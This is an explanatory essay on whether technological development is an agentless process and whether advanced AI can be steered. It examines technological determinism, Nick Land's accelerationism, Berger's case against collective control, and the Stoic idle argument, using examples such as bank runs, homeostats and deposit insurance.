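# Is technological development an agentless process, and can advanced AI be steered?

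## What does it mean to call technological development agentless?

An agentless process is a course of events that no person or organisation plans or controls as a whole, though people act at every step. Examples include the spread of a language and the formation of a traffic jam. Philosophers and historians of technology have long asked whether technological development is also agentless. Artificial intelligence has made the question practical, because people who think that nobody steers technology tend to conclude that nobody can slow AI down or redirect it.

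*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People may put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The paper rejects the image of humanity as a ship's captain, who can choose a destination and avoid storms. The philosopher Nick Land goes further and describes capitalism and technology as one process that drives itself. People who prefer the captain image answer that people do steer technology, and that some of them can be named. Managers at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, decide what to train and when to release it. Compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run AI models, comes from chips and data centres that particular firms build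 and that governments can license or tax.

An agent is anything that can decide what to do and act on that decision, and that might have acted differently had it seen reason to. A person is an agent, and on many accounts so is a company or a state, which makes decisions through boards, votes and chains of command. A process is only a series of events in which earlier ones cause later ones, so it can consist entirely of agents' actions without any agent controlling it. Much of the confusion about "agentless" comes from using the word to mean both that no agent controls a process and that no agents take part in it.

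Academics usually discuss the idea that technological development is agentless under the name technological determinism, a family of views on which technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Those are two separate claims. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner 1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner's survey of these views, gives the claim about society in its strongest form: a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and technical change is the most important single source of social change. Someone could accept all of that and still believe that a ministry had planned every machine. Agentlessness concerns the first claim, about the course that technology takes and who, if anyone, chooses it.

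### Four claims in one word

Calling technological development "agentless" can mean at least four things. The no-designer claim is that nobody planned its overall course. The no-difference claim is that the outcome would be much the same whatever any single participant did. The no-joint-control claim is that no feasible combination of participants could change the outcome. The no-addressee claim is that there is nobody we could sensibly tell that development should go differently. People often argue for one of these claims and then assume the next without further argument, and an ordinary bank run shows why that doesn't work.

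Suppose that a thousand people have each put $1,000 into a bank. The bank keeps $100,000 in cash, which is plenty on a normal day, and has lent out the other $900,000 for years at a time. Then a rumour goes round. The first hundred people at the counter can withdraw their full deposits, but everyone after them has to wait while the bank sells its loans in a hurry, at whatever price it can get. So anyone who expects the others to withdraw does best to get there before them, and each withdrawal gives everyone else more reason to hurry. This is positive feedback, in which a change produces more of the same change. As a result, the bank fails within the week, even though it could have paid everyone in full given time.

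Nobody planned the collapse, and nearly all the depositors would have preferred to avoid it, so the no-designer claim is true here. The no-difference claim is also true, because a depositor who stays at home keeps only a thousandth of the deposits in the bank, which fails anyway. The no-joint-control claim is false. The bank would survive if everyone stayed at home, and although a thousand frightened strangers can hardly arrange that among themselves, a government can arrange it by insuring deposits. Once the state guarantees each depositor's $1,000 whatever happens to the bank, nobody has a reason to queue, and the run does not start. The insurance works by changing what each depositor has reason to do, without ordering anyone to stay at home. Someone who thinks bank runs ought not to happen can therefore say so to the legislature, which could pass the insurance law.

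That case shows that "nobody could stop it together" does not follow from "no single person could stop it". Small changes to the story show that the other two inferences also fail. If a rich customer walks in during the panic and deposits $900,000 in new cash, the bank can pay everyone at the counter. One person has then ended a run that nobody designed, so individuals can make a difference even when there is no designer. Now suppose instead that the country has no insurance scheme and no central bank, and that the rumour started this morning. No feasible combination of people can save the bank by evening. It still makes sense to tell the legislators that this should have gone otherwise and that they should pass the law before the next rumour, because what is feasible depends on which institutions exist, and we can ask people to build institutions.

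If no feasible combination of participants can change an outcome, then no single participant can, since one participant is just the smallest combination. The no-joint-control claim therefore implies the no-difference claim, but not the reverse. Evidence for the no-difference claim does not carry over to the stronger claim. Much of the evidence commonly cited for determinism, especially the many cases in which people independently invented the same device, concerns only what would have happened without a particular inventor. It does not show whether the inventors, their employers and their governments could together have done something else.

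The bank example makes the captain's kind of control look easier than it is in one respect. Deposit insurance comes from a state with authority over the bank and its customers, and no such authority stands above rival states that all want the same technology. Whether those states could arrange something comparable among themselves is a hard empirical question. But joint control does not require a captain's power to pick a destination, because a group that can shift the odds of an outcome already has some control over it. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), the technology researcher danah boyd describes deterministic thinking as having the form "if x, then y" and offers the more modest view that an intervention makes some futures easier to reach and others harder.

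### What might be fixed

A claim that a technology is inevitable can be about five things: whether it appears at all, when it appears, in what order it comes relative to other technologies, what form it takes, and how people use it. Most writers think some of these are settled and others are wide open. Barnett and colleagues hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever anyone now chooses. That covers appearance, order and form. But they concede that people may manage to delay a technology or regulate its use. So even this view leaves timing and use partly open, and most arguments over slowing AI down are about those two.

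The economist Robert Heilbroner made the classic case for a fixed order in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technical progress has only one main road, and nobody can reach nuclear power before electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence, which he called no more than suggestive: inventors often make the same discovery at the same time; technology advances in small steps, so nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700; and informed people can predict technology's general direction decades ahead.

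His deeper reasons were that technology can hardly advance beyond what people know and cannot advance beyond what they are able to make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. An engine that did economical work required large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble getting the piston to fit. A new machine can become a working technology only after many industries have reached a certain level, which happens only as a society slowly accumulates capital.

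This argument gives good support to the claim that a technology cannot arrive before its prerequisites, but much weaker support to the claim that it must arrive at all, because a prerequisite only makes it possible. Heilbroner recognised this. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but failed in both for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in the United States, where the government backed them, labour was expensive and no guild traditions stood in the way. Heilbroner claimed only "soft determinism", William James's phrase, for the influence of machines on social relations. He thought technology looks like an impersonal force in the particular period when markets have released technical change and "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". Banks were in the same position before deposit insurance: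 they lacked an institution, which is far from showing that no institution could do the job.

The best-known reply to determinism about the form a technology takes comes from two sociologists, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), they proposed treating machines as social constructs, as sociologists of science had begun to treat scientific facts. Different social groups see different problems in the same object, which they call interpretative flexibility, and a design becomes settled only when the argument among those groups ends, which they call closure. Their main example is the bicycle. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes from UMSL, Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it. It was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not care about vibration.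 Then riders found that it was faster, which won over the groups that comfort had not, and the tyre became standard as the answer to a different problem from the one it was meant to solve.

A determinist can reply that physics made the air tyre faster, and that any society with roads and rubber would have ended up with it. The constructivist answer is that speed decided the matter only because people who wanted speed had a say in it. Both points seem right, but they concern the form the bicycle took, not whether there would have been bicycles at all. Historians have still tended to draw a broader lesson from cases like this. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection that reprints Heilbroner's essay, those who look closely at where technologies come from generally find that they are social products and can be democratically controlled.

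### An engine with people inside

Jacques Ellul, the French social theorist whose work gave Winner the phrase "autonomous technology", wrote about what he called technique. EBSCO's reference entry on him defines this as the whole body of efficient methods in every field of human activity, of which the assembly line is one example. His subject was therefore broader than machinery, though people accuse him more than any other writer of believing that machines have taken over. He held that technique augments itself, because each new method makes several others possible, as the internal combustion engine led to the car and the submarine. He also held that the number of methods grows geometrically, because they combine across fields.

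Winner explains technological expansion without any mysterious force, reducing the argument to three conditions: people everywhere want innovations and adopt them, every technical field has an organised body of people looking for them, and there is a stock of existing techniques to recombine. Where all three hold, expansion follows. Ellul granted that governments choose which research to fund and that any particular technique may stall. His claim was about techniques as a whole, where he thought such choices cancel out. Human beings are always necessary, he wrote, but anyone with the training will do. Of the four claims, he forcefully asserted "no difference" and then treated "no joint control" as if it followed. Yet all three of Winner's conditions are facts about what people want and how they organise themselves, and such facts have changed before.

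Winner admired Ellul's nerve but thought he had the history of science partly wrong, since discovery is less linear and cumulative than Ellul supposed. He also thought Ellul blurred the line between inventing a thing and using it. His more awkward doubt was whether Ellul had discovered that individuals are insignificant or had assumed it. Ellul worked in the tradition of Émile Durkheim, who told sociologists to explain social facts by other social facts, not by individual minds, so Ellul's method left individuals out from the start.

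Winner himself preferred to speak of technological drift, and his best illustration is the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland, who began to herd reindeer with snowmobiles in the 1960s. They chose the machines deliberately, because one fast roundup could replace a winter of close herding. The reindeer went half wild and bore fewer calves, possibly from the strain of the mechanised roundups. Families that could not afford the machines sold their animals, and a highly egalitarian community very quickly became stratified. Nobody chose these results, so the case strongly supports the claim that technological development has no designer. But it doesn't show that the herders could not have agreed to limit the machines once they saw the calf numbers fall.

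The political scientist Bruce Bimber, a contributor to Smith's volume, distinguished three senses of technological determinism, which StudySmart's *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism* lists as normative, nomological and unintended-consequences accounts. On a normative account, technology seems autonomous because people have let efficiency and productivity displace their political and ethical standards. On a nomological account, technology develops and acts on society by something like laws of nature, whatever anyone's standards are. On an unintended-consequences account, technology merely has effects that no one foresaw. Such effects, as in the reindeer case, support only the no-designer claim. A normative account more or less assumes there are people to appeal to, since people who have given up a standard can take it up again. Only a nomological account comes close to implying that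 no combination of people could change the course of technology, and it is the account that the historical evidence supports least.

### A useful model is not a census

We can sometimes reasonably describe a group of agents as if it contained none. The gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following a single molecule. Traffic engineers similarly treat the cars on a motorway as a fluid, in which the number passing a point each hour equals the number per kilometre multiplied by their average speed. From this they can work out where a jam will form and how it will travel backwards up the road. Each driver has a reason for travelling, but the engineers can leave these reasons out of their equations because, for this purpose, they average out.

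Such a model deliberately leaves things out, so its success does not show that those things don't exist. Nor does it show that nobody can intervene, since engineers use the fluid model to set speed limits. Some writers on technology still go further. Kevin Kelly, for example, proposes that technology forms a "technium", a collective organism with its own evolution. In an essay for *Palladium*, the entrepreneur and investor Zimmerman (2026) objects that a process can have emergent properties without being an organism. He accepts that technologies build on one another in an order nobody chose, but denies that this makes the order a being with purposes.

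The comparison with gases also fails in one respect: people, unlike molecules, can hear predictions about themselves and act on them. A news report predicting a bank run, for example, can lead people to queue outside the bank. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen made the same point about determinism in a line that opens Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). They observed that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and their belief has real consequences. A developer who is sure that a system is coming regardless has one less reason to hold it back.

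Averaging also works only with large numbers. The gas law holds because a jar contains an enormous number of molecules and none of them matters much. Modelling traffic as a fluid works on a busy motorway but fails on a single-track lane, where one lorry driver who stops can cause a jam. An agentless model of technology may therefore work well for the spread of metalworking over three thousand years and badly for a decision that a few companies make in the same year.

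## Why do accelerationists say that capitalism and technology drive themselves?

Nick Land does not offer his account of capitalism as a convenient simplification, the way a traffic engineer treats cars as a fluid. He thinks that the process really does run itself, and that human beings carry it along without directing it. Land is a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s and later became a leading writer of neoreaction, an online movement hostile to democracy. He did not invent the word for his position. According to *A Marxist heresy*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, the critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" in 2010 to attack the idea that the way out of capitalism is to speed it up. Land took up the name later. People now use it for the wider view that capitalism and technology grow by feeding on each other, and that we should intensify this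 growth or at any rate cannot expect to restrain it. (Some on the violent far right also use the word, for attacks that they hope will speed up social conflict. That is a different subject.)

### Growth that feeds on itself

Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), starts from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. A thermostat works by negative feedback: it turns the heating on when the room cools and off when the room warms, so the temperature stays close to where somebody set it. Land thinks modern history is a case of positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same change. Commerce and industry each make the other grow. For example, a merchant who finds more buyers for cloth has a reason to pay for faster looms. Faster looms make cloth cheaper, which attracts more buyers, and the profit pays for the next loom.

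Land concludes that the loop becomes more autonomous as it tightens, because it depends less on anything outside itself. He also concludes that it has no purpose except to grow, since nothing outside it supplies one, which is why he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

Positive feedback does not always produce growth without limit. Suppose every extra £100 that merchants invest leads, through cheaper goods and higher sales, to another £110 of investment. The £110 then leads to £121, and investment keeps growing. If £100 leads to only £90, the feedback is still positive, but the next round brings £81, and the whole series never adds up to more than £1,000. The outcome depends on how much investment each round produces, which taxes, interest rates and laws can change. Land acknowledges this when he says that his loop describes "uncompensated capitalism", and he treats whatever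 slows it as an inhibition of real capitalism. But that is only his choice of what to call real capitalism.

Land's favourite image has the same gap. He compares modernity to the explosion of a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a larger fusion explosion. But fission also happens in power stations, where operators use control rods to hold the chain reaction steady. So even if the economy works like a chain reaction, Land still has to show that nobody can regulate it the way operators regulate a reactor.

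Land's argument for this is the best part of the essay. Thinking takes time, and people tend to assume that they will always have as much of it as they have had before. If the process speeds up and deliberation doesn't, the time available for each decision shrinks, until events "increasingly just happen". Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass a law. It can keep up with a technology that changes every ten years, but if the technology changes every year, a law written for one generation of machines takes effect when the fourth has already arrived. Land expects people to notice the danger and call for action only when it is too late to act.

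This argument is plausible, since parliaments have been slow to respond to computers, and it doesn't require any mysterious force. But it shows only that slow institutions lose control, which is a narrower claim than the one he makes. Rules that people agree on in advance can take effect quickly. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too far in a day, so nobody has to make that decision during the crash.

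### "Accelerate the process"

The accelerationist tradition began with political advice, which seems at odds with the idea that nobody is steering. Land quotes *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked which path was revolutionary. The economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether to go further into the market instead and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche. Land finds the same idea in an 1848 speech in which Karl Marx said he would vote for free trade because it would hasten the social revolution.

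Deleuze and Guattari used the word deterritorialisation for the way markets dissolve old social arrangements. A serf who becomes a wage labourer, for example, is no longer tied to his lord's land and can work wherever someone will pay him. But they also thought that capitalism restores much of what it dissolves. The Australian philosopher Vincent Le (2018) explains in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science* that, in their view, capitalism can organise production only through families and states, so it never escapes them altogether. Land kept their claim that capitalism dissolves old arrangements but dropped their claim that it also rebuilds them.

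When Lê and Land discussed this in Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land replied that he didn't care what Deleuze and Guattari had wanted. But whether states keep reasserting themselves is a question of fact, and later in the conversation Land complains bitterly that they do, much as Deleuze and Guattari said they would. He says governments treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs and spend the proceeds on social projects, when they could reinvest them in more capitalism.

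### Capitalism as an artificial intelligence

In "Machinic Desire", an essay from the early 1990s, Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. The Dangerous Maybe's *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* states the thesis more soberly, describing capitalism as the process by which artificial superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond ours, comes into existence. Le notes that Land drew on I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who had warned that machines able to improve themselves would soon surpass humans. Land accepted their forecast but welcomed the prospect.

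The accelerationist argument contains two ideas: a prediction that competition among firms will produce superintelligence, and a claim that a market is already a kind of intelligence. Lê gives the clearest account of why someone might believe the second. Competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production, or rivals will undersell them, so improving the means becomes an end in itself. Competition also tests those improvements, because firms try different technologies and see from their costs and profits which ones work. Lê compares this with the instrumental convergence thesis of Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, which holds that an intelligent system with almost any goal will pursue certain subgoals because they help with nearly everything. Lê's version differs in that improving the means is the only goal.

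A process that tries many things, keeps what succeeds and builds on it resembles a learning system. Like natural selection, it can find solutions that no participant understood in advance. But people can still set rules for a process that nobody directs. When governments banned leaded petrol, car makers competed to build engines that ran without it. The competition was as intense and decentralised as before, but it now served a goal that legislators had chosen.

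Lê and Land both draw on the Austrian School of economics, whose members explained how markets can produce order that nobody designed. Lê reports that its two most famous members disagreed about the nature of markets. Friedrich Hayek saw the market as a self-organising system that emerges spontaneously. Ludwig von Mises repeatedly denied that it was an autonomous machine. He accepted that it has properties nobody intended, but held that these can always be traced to the conscious decisions of individuals. Lê sides with Hayek. Land admires Hayek's instincts more, though he thinks Mises built the greater system.

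Suppose a frost ruins much of the world's coffee crop. The price rises, and millions of people drink a little less, most without hearing about the frost. Hayek's followers can point out that nobody has the whole adjustment in mind, and Mises's followers can answer that it consists entirely of people deciding whether to buy another cup. Both are right, since nobody designed the outcome and agents were involved throughout. But we can't infer from either point whether people acting together could have produced a different outcome, because a government could tax or ration coffee under either description.

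Le quotes a more pointed objection from Ray Brassier, a philosopher who co-edited Land's collected writings. Brassier says that global capitalism, however impersonal it looks, rests on the ordinary psychological traits of brokers, managers, workers and shoppers, who are its "indispensable support system". If enough people stopped wanting new things, the loop would falter. Some theorists have since tried to describe capitalism without this dependence. *Exocapitalism*, by Marek Poliks and Roberto Alonso Trillo, treats capital as having no relation to labour at all (reviewed in e-flux, 2026). Land himself expects machines to make human beings dispensable, but Brassier's objection is about what has kept capitalism running so far.

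### Escape and containment

In the conversation with Lê, Land explains why capitalism took off in some places and not in others, a question his shorter writings mostly leave out. Following the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, by way of Deleuze and Guattari, he suggests that human societies have generally worked to keep capitalism from emerging. In his account, it emerged in northern Italy because the city states could not agree among themselves. If one city refused a military engineer's ideas, he could offer them to its rival, and a city that gained an advantage from them put pressure on the others. China, by contrast, he says, was "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening" until foreign powers humiliated it in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

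Land worries that if China came to dominate the world and no longer had to compete with anyone, its government would gradually put capitalism back into containment. He says the present Communist Party could tear down the whole market economy at any time, and refrains because doing so would be foolish. He also borrows an argument from Curtis Yarvin, the American blogger who proposed running states as companies, that ordinary property rights exist only because a political authority permits them. Land therefore thinks free-market economists are naive when they describe how capitalism would work without political interference, because capitalism has never been free of it.

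These remarks offer a different theory from the 2017 essay, which holds that capitalism drives itself by its nature. Land now says that capitalism is basically "the exploitation of the coordination problem", so it runs away only where rival powers fail to act together. The no-joint-control claim, that no feasible combination of participants could change the outcome, therefore holds only under certain conditions, and those conditions were absent for centuries in one of the largest societies in history. Land can fairly answer that today's states are rivals and that none of them rules the world, which makes his claim a good deal more credible for the present. But this answer replaces a question about the inner nature of capital, which evidence can't settle, with an empirical one about what states can agree on.

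Lê restates this idea by saying that if capitalism is an artificial intelligence, then politics is an AI safety project, in which social democracy and fascism tried to subordinate capitalism and communism tried to abolish it. Land agrees that anti-capitalism and AI safety are at least closely analogous. On this view, a law that limits the training of AI models is one of a long line of attempts to contain capitalism, some of which worked for a very long time.

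### Berger's case that steering must fail

Unconditional accelerationism is the strand that rules out collective steering and so offers no political programme. Edmund Berger argued for it in detail in *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), published by Synthetic Zero. He begins with Marx's formula M–C–M′, in which money buys commodities and selling them brings in more money. Someone who buys goods for £100 and sells them for £110 can reinvest the £110, and after eight rounds at the same rate of return has £214. Berger thinks that expanding production also creates trade networks, that new technology lowers prices and draws more people into the market, and that the movement of people, money and goods breaks up firms, beliefs and political institutions. In his account, each of these changes helps drive the others.

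Berger argues that neither one government nor several could manage this, drawing on Yaneer Bar-Yam, founder of the New England Complex Systems Institute. In what Bar-Yam calls a control hierarchy, people coordinate only through a chain of command, as in an army. That works while the organisation's tasks are fairly simple. As society's "complexity profile" rises (roughly, how much detail it takes to describe what a society is doing at each scale), hierarchies tend to give way to networks. Bar-Yam also expects each manager to supervise fewer people, which is expensive because it requires more managers. An organisation of 1,000 workers needs 111 managers if each supervises ten people, and about 250 if each supervises five. Berger concludes that size becomes a liability and that any power to navigate will pass to smaller firms and eventually to individuals.

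Eight years later, in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) took it as obvious that a few familiar corporations, such as Google and Amazon, dominate life online. So in the industry where change was fastest, large organisations have coped much better than Berger's argument suggests they would. Perhaps the crumbling has been slow to start, but Berger gives no date by which it should have begun.

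Berger's next step concerns what the scholar James Scott called legibility. Officials can manage only what they can observe and classify. A government cannot tax land, for example, without a register of who owns it. Berger goes much further, holding that planning of any kind requires the ability to tabulate and command every variable that might matter. If that were true, nobody could plan anything. A thermostat keeps a house warm by measuring only the temperature, and a state that insures bank deposits needs to know how much each account holds, but not which rumours the depositors have heard or how easily they panic.

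Berger takes evidence from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby's homeostats, machines that reacted to one another and, when something upset their balance, changed their internal settings until the whole group settled down. According to the historian Andrew Pickering, whom Berger quotes, four fully interconnected homeostats with twenty-five possible states each could settle in a couple of seconds, but a hundred would need many orders of magnitude longer than the age of the universe. Even if ninety-nine found a balance, the hundredth would probably set them all going again.

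Four machines with twenty-five states each have 25⁴ possible combinations, or 390,625. A hundred such machines have 25¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10¹³⁹. Suppose that only one combination is stable and that the machines try about 200,000 combinations a second. Four machines could try every combination in about two seconds, but a hundred would need about 3 × 10¹³⁴ seconds, compared with the universe's age of roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

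But all of this depends on the machines being fully interconnected. If the hundred are split into twenty-five separate groups of four, each group settles in a couple of seconds. Even if the groups took turns, the whole set would be stable in under a minute. With a few connections between groups, one group could sometimes disturb another and slow things down, but the time would stay far below the first figure as long as most disturbances died out where they started. Pickering attributes the delay to both the number of participants and the density of their connections. Real economies lie between the two extremes. A bakery in Lyon does not react to every decision at a shipyard in Busan, and borders, contracts and separate legal systems keep many disturbances local.

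The homeostats also hit on a balance by chance, while people can work out which arrangements are likely to succeed and copy the ones that have. The calculation therefore shows that a very large society in which everything reacted to everything else could not find stability by blind trial and error, but it doesn't rule out a handful of governments agreeing to slow down one technology.

Berger anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that people could make society more manageable by cutting connections, but says they would have to restrict the movement of people, goods and money, obstruct technological development and limit people's ability to make and use tools. He thinks this is unlikely. This conclusion is much weaker than the one he set out to prove, because it says that control would require sacrifices and predicts that nobody will make them. The prediction may be correct, but testing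 it means looking at what societies have given up to restrain a technology, and the homeostats provide no evidence about that.

Berger's argument also depends heavily on the phrase "in the long run." A reader commenting on the essay objected that Berger had presented a general truth about impermanence as if it were a practical finding. Every institution falls apart eventually, and people still have to manage in the meantime. Berger would count a treaty that delayed a dangerous technology for forty years and then collapsed as a failed attempt at control, though the people who lived through those forty years might not consider it a failure.

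### Antipraxis

Marxists complained that unconditional accelerationism had no "praxis", their term for action guided by theory. Vincent Garton, another unconditional accelerationist, replied by offering "antipraxis". *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, a 2020 blog post by Xenogothic, quotes his explanation and tries to correct the common misreading that antipraxis means doing nothing.

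Garton objects to the question "What is to be done?", made famous by Lenin, because he thinks it assumes that human action is the measure of the world. "Do nothing" still answers that question, and he calls it the most tedious answer available. His own answers are "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". People may act as they please so long as they give up the idea that their action will direct the whole. Xenogothic contrasts this with what Land calls horrorism, which does recommend doing nothing. Xenogothic also suggests reading praxis as action organised by institutions such as political parties, and antipraxis as practice that has got free of them. Berger similarly objects only to collective attempts to navigate, and he leaves room for trading beyond the state's reach and for leaving a society altogether. A programmer who writes encryption software because she wants private messages is acting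 in the way these writers describe, unlike one who joins a party that plans to nationalise the software industry.

This position is more coherent than critics often allow, but it gives much less guidance than its tone suggests. Garton bases it on the unimportance of "unidirectional human agency" compared with the vast processes of capital accumulation. Even if he is right that one person's efforts make no difference at that scale, someone may still want to spend her life campaigning for a law on AI, and "do what thou wilt" gives her no reason to stop. The position includes a forecast that she will fail, which rests on arguments like Berger's. Another problem, raised by the commenter on Berger's essay, is that if the public gives up trying to steer, some smaller group will probably try to do it in secret.

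### People who want to push

Other accelerationists agreed that capitalism drives technology forward but refused to resign themselves to where it leads. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which became the founding text of left-accelerationism. They wanted to take over capitalism's technological dynamism and put it to other uses. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes a summary that lists their aims as universal basic income and automation beyond scarcity. According to the introduction to Fillip's interview with the pair, *Speed Trials*, they also believed that local politics cannot solve global problems, and proposed salvaging the usable parts of the present system for a post-capitalist future. They wrote that the future "must be cracked open once again", a line O'Sullivan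 uses as the epigraph to *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*. The line implies that this future would not arrive by itself, so left-accelerationists clearly believed that people acting together could change where technology goes.

Land dismissed the left-accelerationists. He thought that their programme required "a wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration, because he defined capital as whatever accelerates society. But this definition doesn't settle whether their programme could work. If a public agency, answerable to voters and making no profit, developed new medicines faster than any company, Land would have to call the agency capital. Left-accelerationists could accept that label and still have the kind of agency they wanted. Land made a stronger point in 2017 when he observed that their movement had slid back into ordinary socialist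 politics, though a movement can fail for many reasons besides the impossibility of what it wanted.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 with a set of principles that appealed to thermodynamics. Its founders argued that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use up more energy, that life, markets and machine intelligence are all part of this tendency, and that people should help it along. Even if the physics is right, the advice doesn't follow from it. Fire releases the energy stored in a dry forest, but firefighters still put it out. A tendency that operates over the history of the universe also doesn't determine what happens to AI in the next ten years. If the laws of physics did guarantee rapid progress, it would happen without a movement demanding it.

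The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape, brought similar hopes to a wider audience with a 2023 manifesto. He calls Land one of the "patron saints" of his techno-optimism, though d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, says that Land would deny being an optimist. Noys describes e/acc as hoping to spread human consciousness, or whatever replaces it, throughout the universe, but Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In a 2026 essay that Science and Culture Today quotes, Lê says that Land's ideas diverge radically from what accelerationism usually means today.

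Andreessen's conduct is also hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can hold technology back. According to Lê's account, relayed by Science and Culture Today, Andreessen moved his political support to the Republicans because he believed that the Democratic administration was trying to dictate terms to Silicon Valley. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. He would have had little reason to take either step if he thought governments could not slow technology down. The e/acc movement also depends on the belief that they can, because its members campaign against regulation on the ground that it would work.

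Noys, who named accelerationism, now regards most of it as dead. The left-wing version has faded into more sober forms, he writes, while right-wing accelerationism persists among violent extremists and, as e/acc, in corporate boardrooms. He grants that the accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology, but thinks they largely replaced that fear with love. He mainly objects that they treated technology as a mythic force rather than a social reality, and so lost sight of who controls it.

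Noys has been criticising the movement for fifteen years and asserts this more than he argues for it. He is also a little unfair to left-accelerationists, whose central aim was control. But he seems to be right about Land, whose 2017 essay discusses the destiny of capital at length and never mentions who owns the machines, who pays for them or who could switch them off.

### Willing the end of willing

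Brassier raised a more fundamental objection in 2010, at a symposium on accelerationism at Goldsmiths in London, when he asked, "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* sets out the reasoning. Land holds that a material process produces our thoughts, and that thinking gives us neither a true picture of that process nor any power over it. Xenogothic compares us to a car that something else is driving. If Land is right, we can't act on the advice to "accelerate the process".

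A person can choose to lose the ability to choose. A patient does this when she agrees to a general anaesthetic, and she can do it because she has not yet had the injection. An accelerationist can therefore consistently say that human beings still have some control and ought to hand it over to machines, but not that they have no control now and ought to give it up. Brassier's objection defeats only the second position. The first, however, concedes what Land's opponents have been saying, that humans can still make the decision.

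Le reports a related difficulty. If thought cannot grasp the real process, how does Land know that it is a runaway loop, or that it ends in superintelligence? He might concede that we can understand the process partially, well enough to make out its general shape. That would be reasonable to say of any large system, but it weakens the case against planning, since people who understand a loop well enough to describe it may understand it well enough to interfere.

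Garton's antipraxis avoids the paradox because he asks nobody to accelerate anything, so he has no act of will to explain. But this also means he cannot tell anyone that regulating AI would be wrong.

Lê says that academics often ask him whether he is for the process he describes, and that he tends to dismiss the question because critical philosophy isn't about that. Land agrees. An astronomer can predict that the sun will die without being in favour of it, and a philosopher of capitalism could be just as detached. But Land isn't. In the same conversation, he says that he loves Deleuze and Guattari insofar as they are accelerationists, wishes well to Javier Milei, Argentina's libertarian president, and thinks that Chinese dominance would be a bad outcome from the standpoint of capital's escape. These are preferences about events that Land plainly believes could go either way.

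Lê's own solution is to imagine humanity on a track that it cannot leave. Political will can't change the destination, but it can speed the journey up or slow it down. Land told him that this was exactly right, and compared the problem to Calvinism, in which God has ordained everything and human beings must still act as though the future were open. Land admits that Calvinists never resolved this problem, but says they did not abolish human freedom to solve it.

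This answers Brassier, because there is no contradiction in willing a speed. But accepting it means conceding most of what advocates of slowing AI down have asked for. Someone who wants twenty more years before machines surpass human beings doesn't need to claim that humanity can change the direction of the process. Lê even describes containment as the maximal form of political deceleration. If politics can nearly halt the process for generations, as Land says China once did, it is hard to say what its fixed direction still determines.

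## If no one controls the process, can anyone be told what they should do?

Land's comparison with Calvinism touches on a puzzle much older than capitalism. If the outcome is already settled, why should anyone make an effort? Ancient critics of the Stoics, who believed that fate governs everything, made this into what they called the idle argument. Cicero gives an example in *de Fato*, a dialogue of 44 BC. If a sick man is going to recover, he will recover whether or not he sees a doctor, and if he isn't, seeing one won't change that. He must either recover or not, so there is no point in seeing a doctor. Cicero adds that the argument doesn't need fate, because it works just as well if one of the two predictions, that he will recover or that he won't, has always been true.

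People reason in much the same way about AI when they say that holding back is useless if machines that surpass us are coming and unnecessary if they aren't. This reasoning accounts for some of the appeal of the no-addressee claim, that there is nobody we could sensibly tell that development should go differently.

### Fated along with the doctor

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, rejected the idle argument although he believed in fate. The Roman writer Gellius reports in *Noctes Atticae* that Chrysippus defined fate as an eternal and unalterable chain of circumstances, but still held that we control our plans and decisions.

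Chrysippus answered by separating two kinds of prediction. "Socrates will die on that day" may be true whatever Socrates does. But "Laius will father Oedipus" can be true only if Laius sleeps with his wife, and "Milo will wrestle at Olympia" only if Milo has an opponent. Chrysippus called events of this second kind "confatal", meaning that they are fated only together with the actions that bring them about. If the sick man is fated to recover through treatment, he is also fated to call the doctor.

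Paulo Ferreira's version of the idle argument in modern logical symbols is formally valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The faulty premise is that if a patient will recover, he would recover even without a doctor. The prediction that he will recover can be correct even if the claim about what would happen if he acted differently is false.

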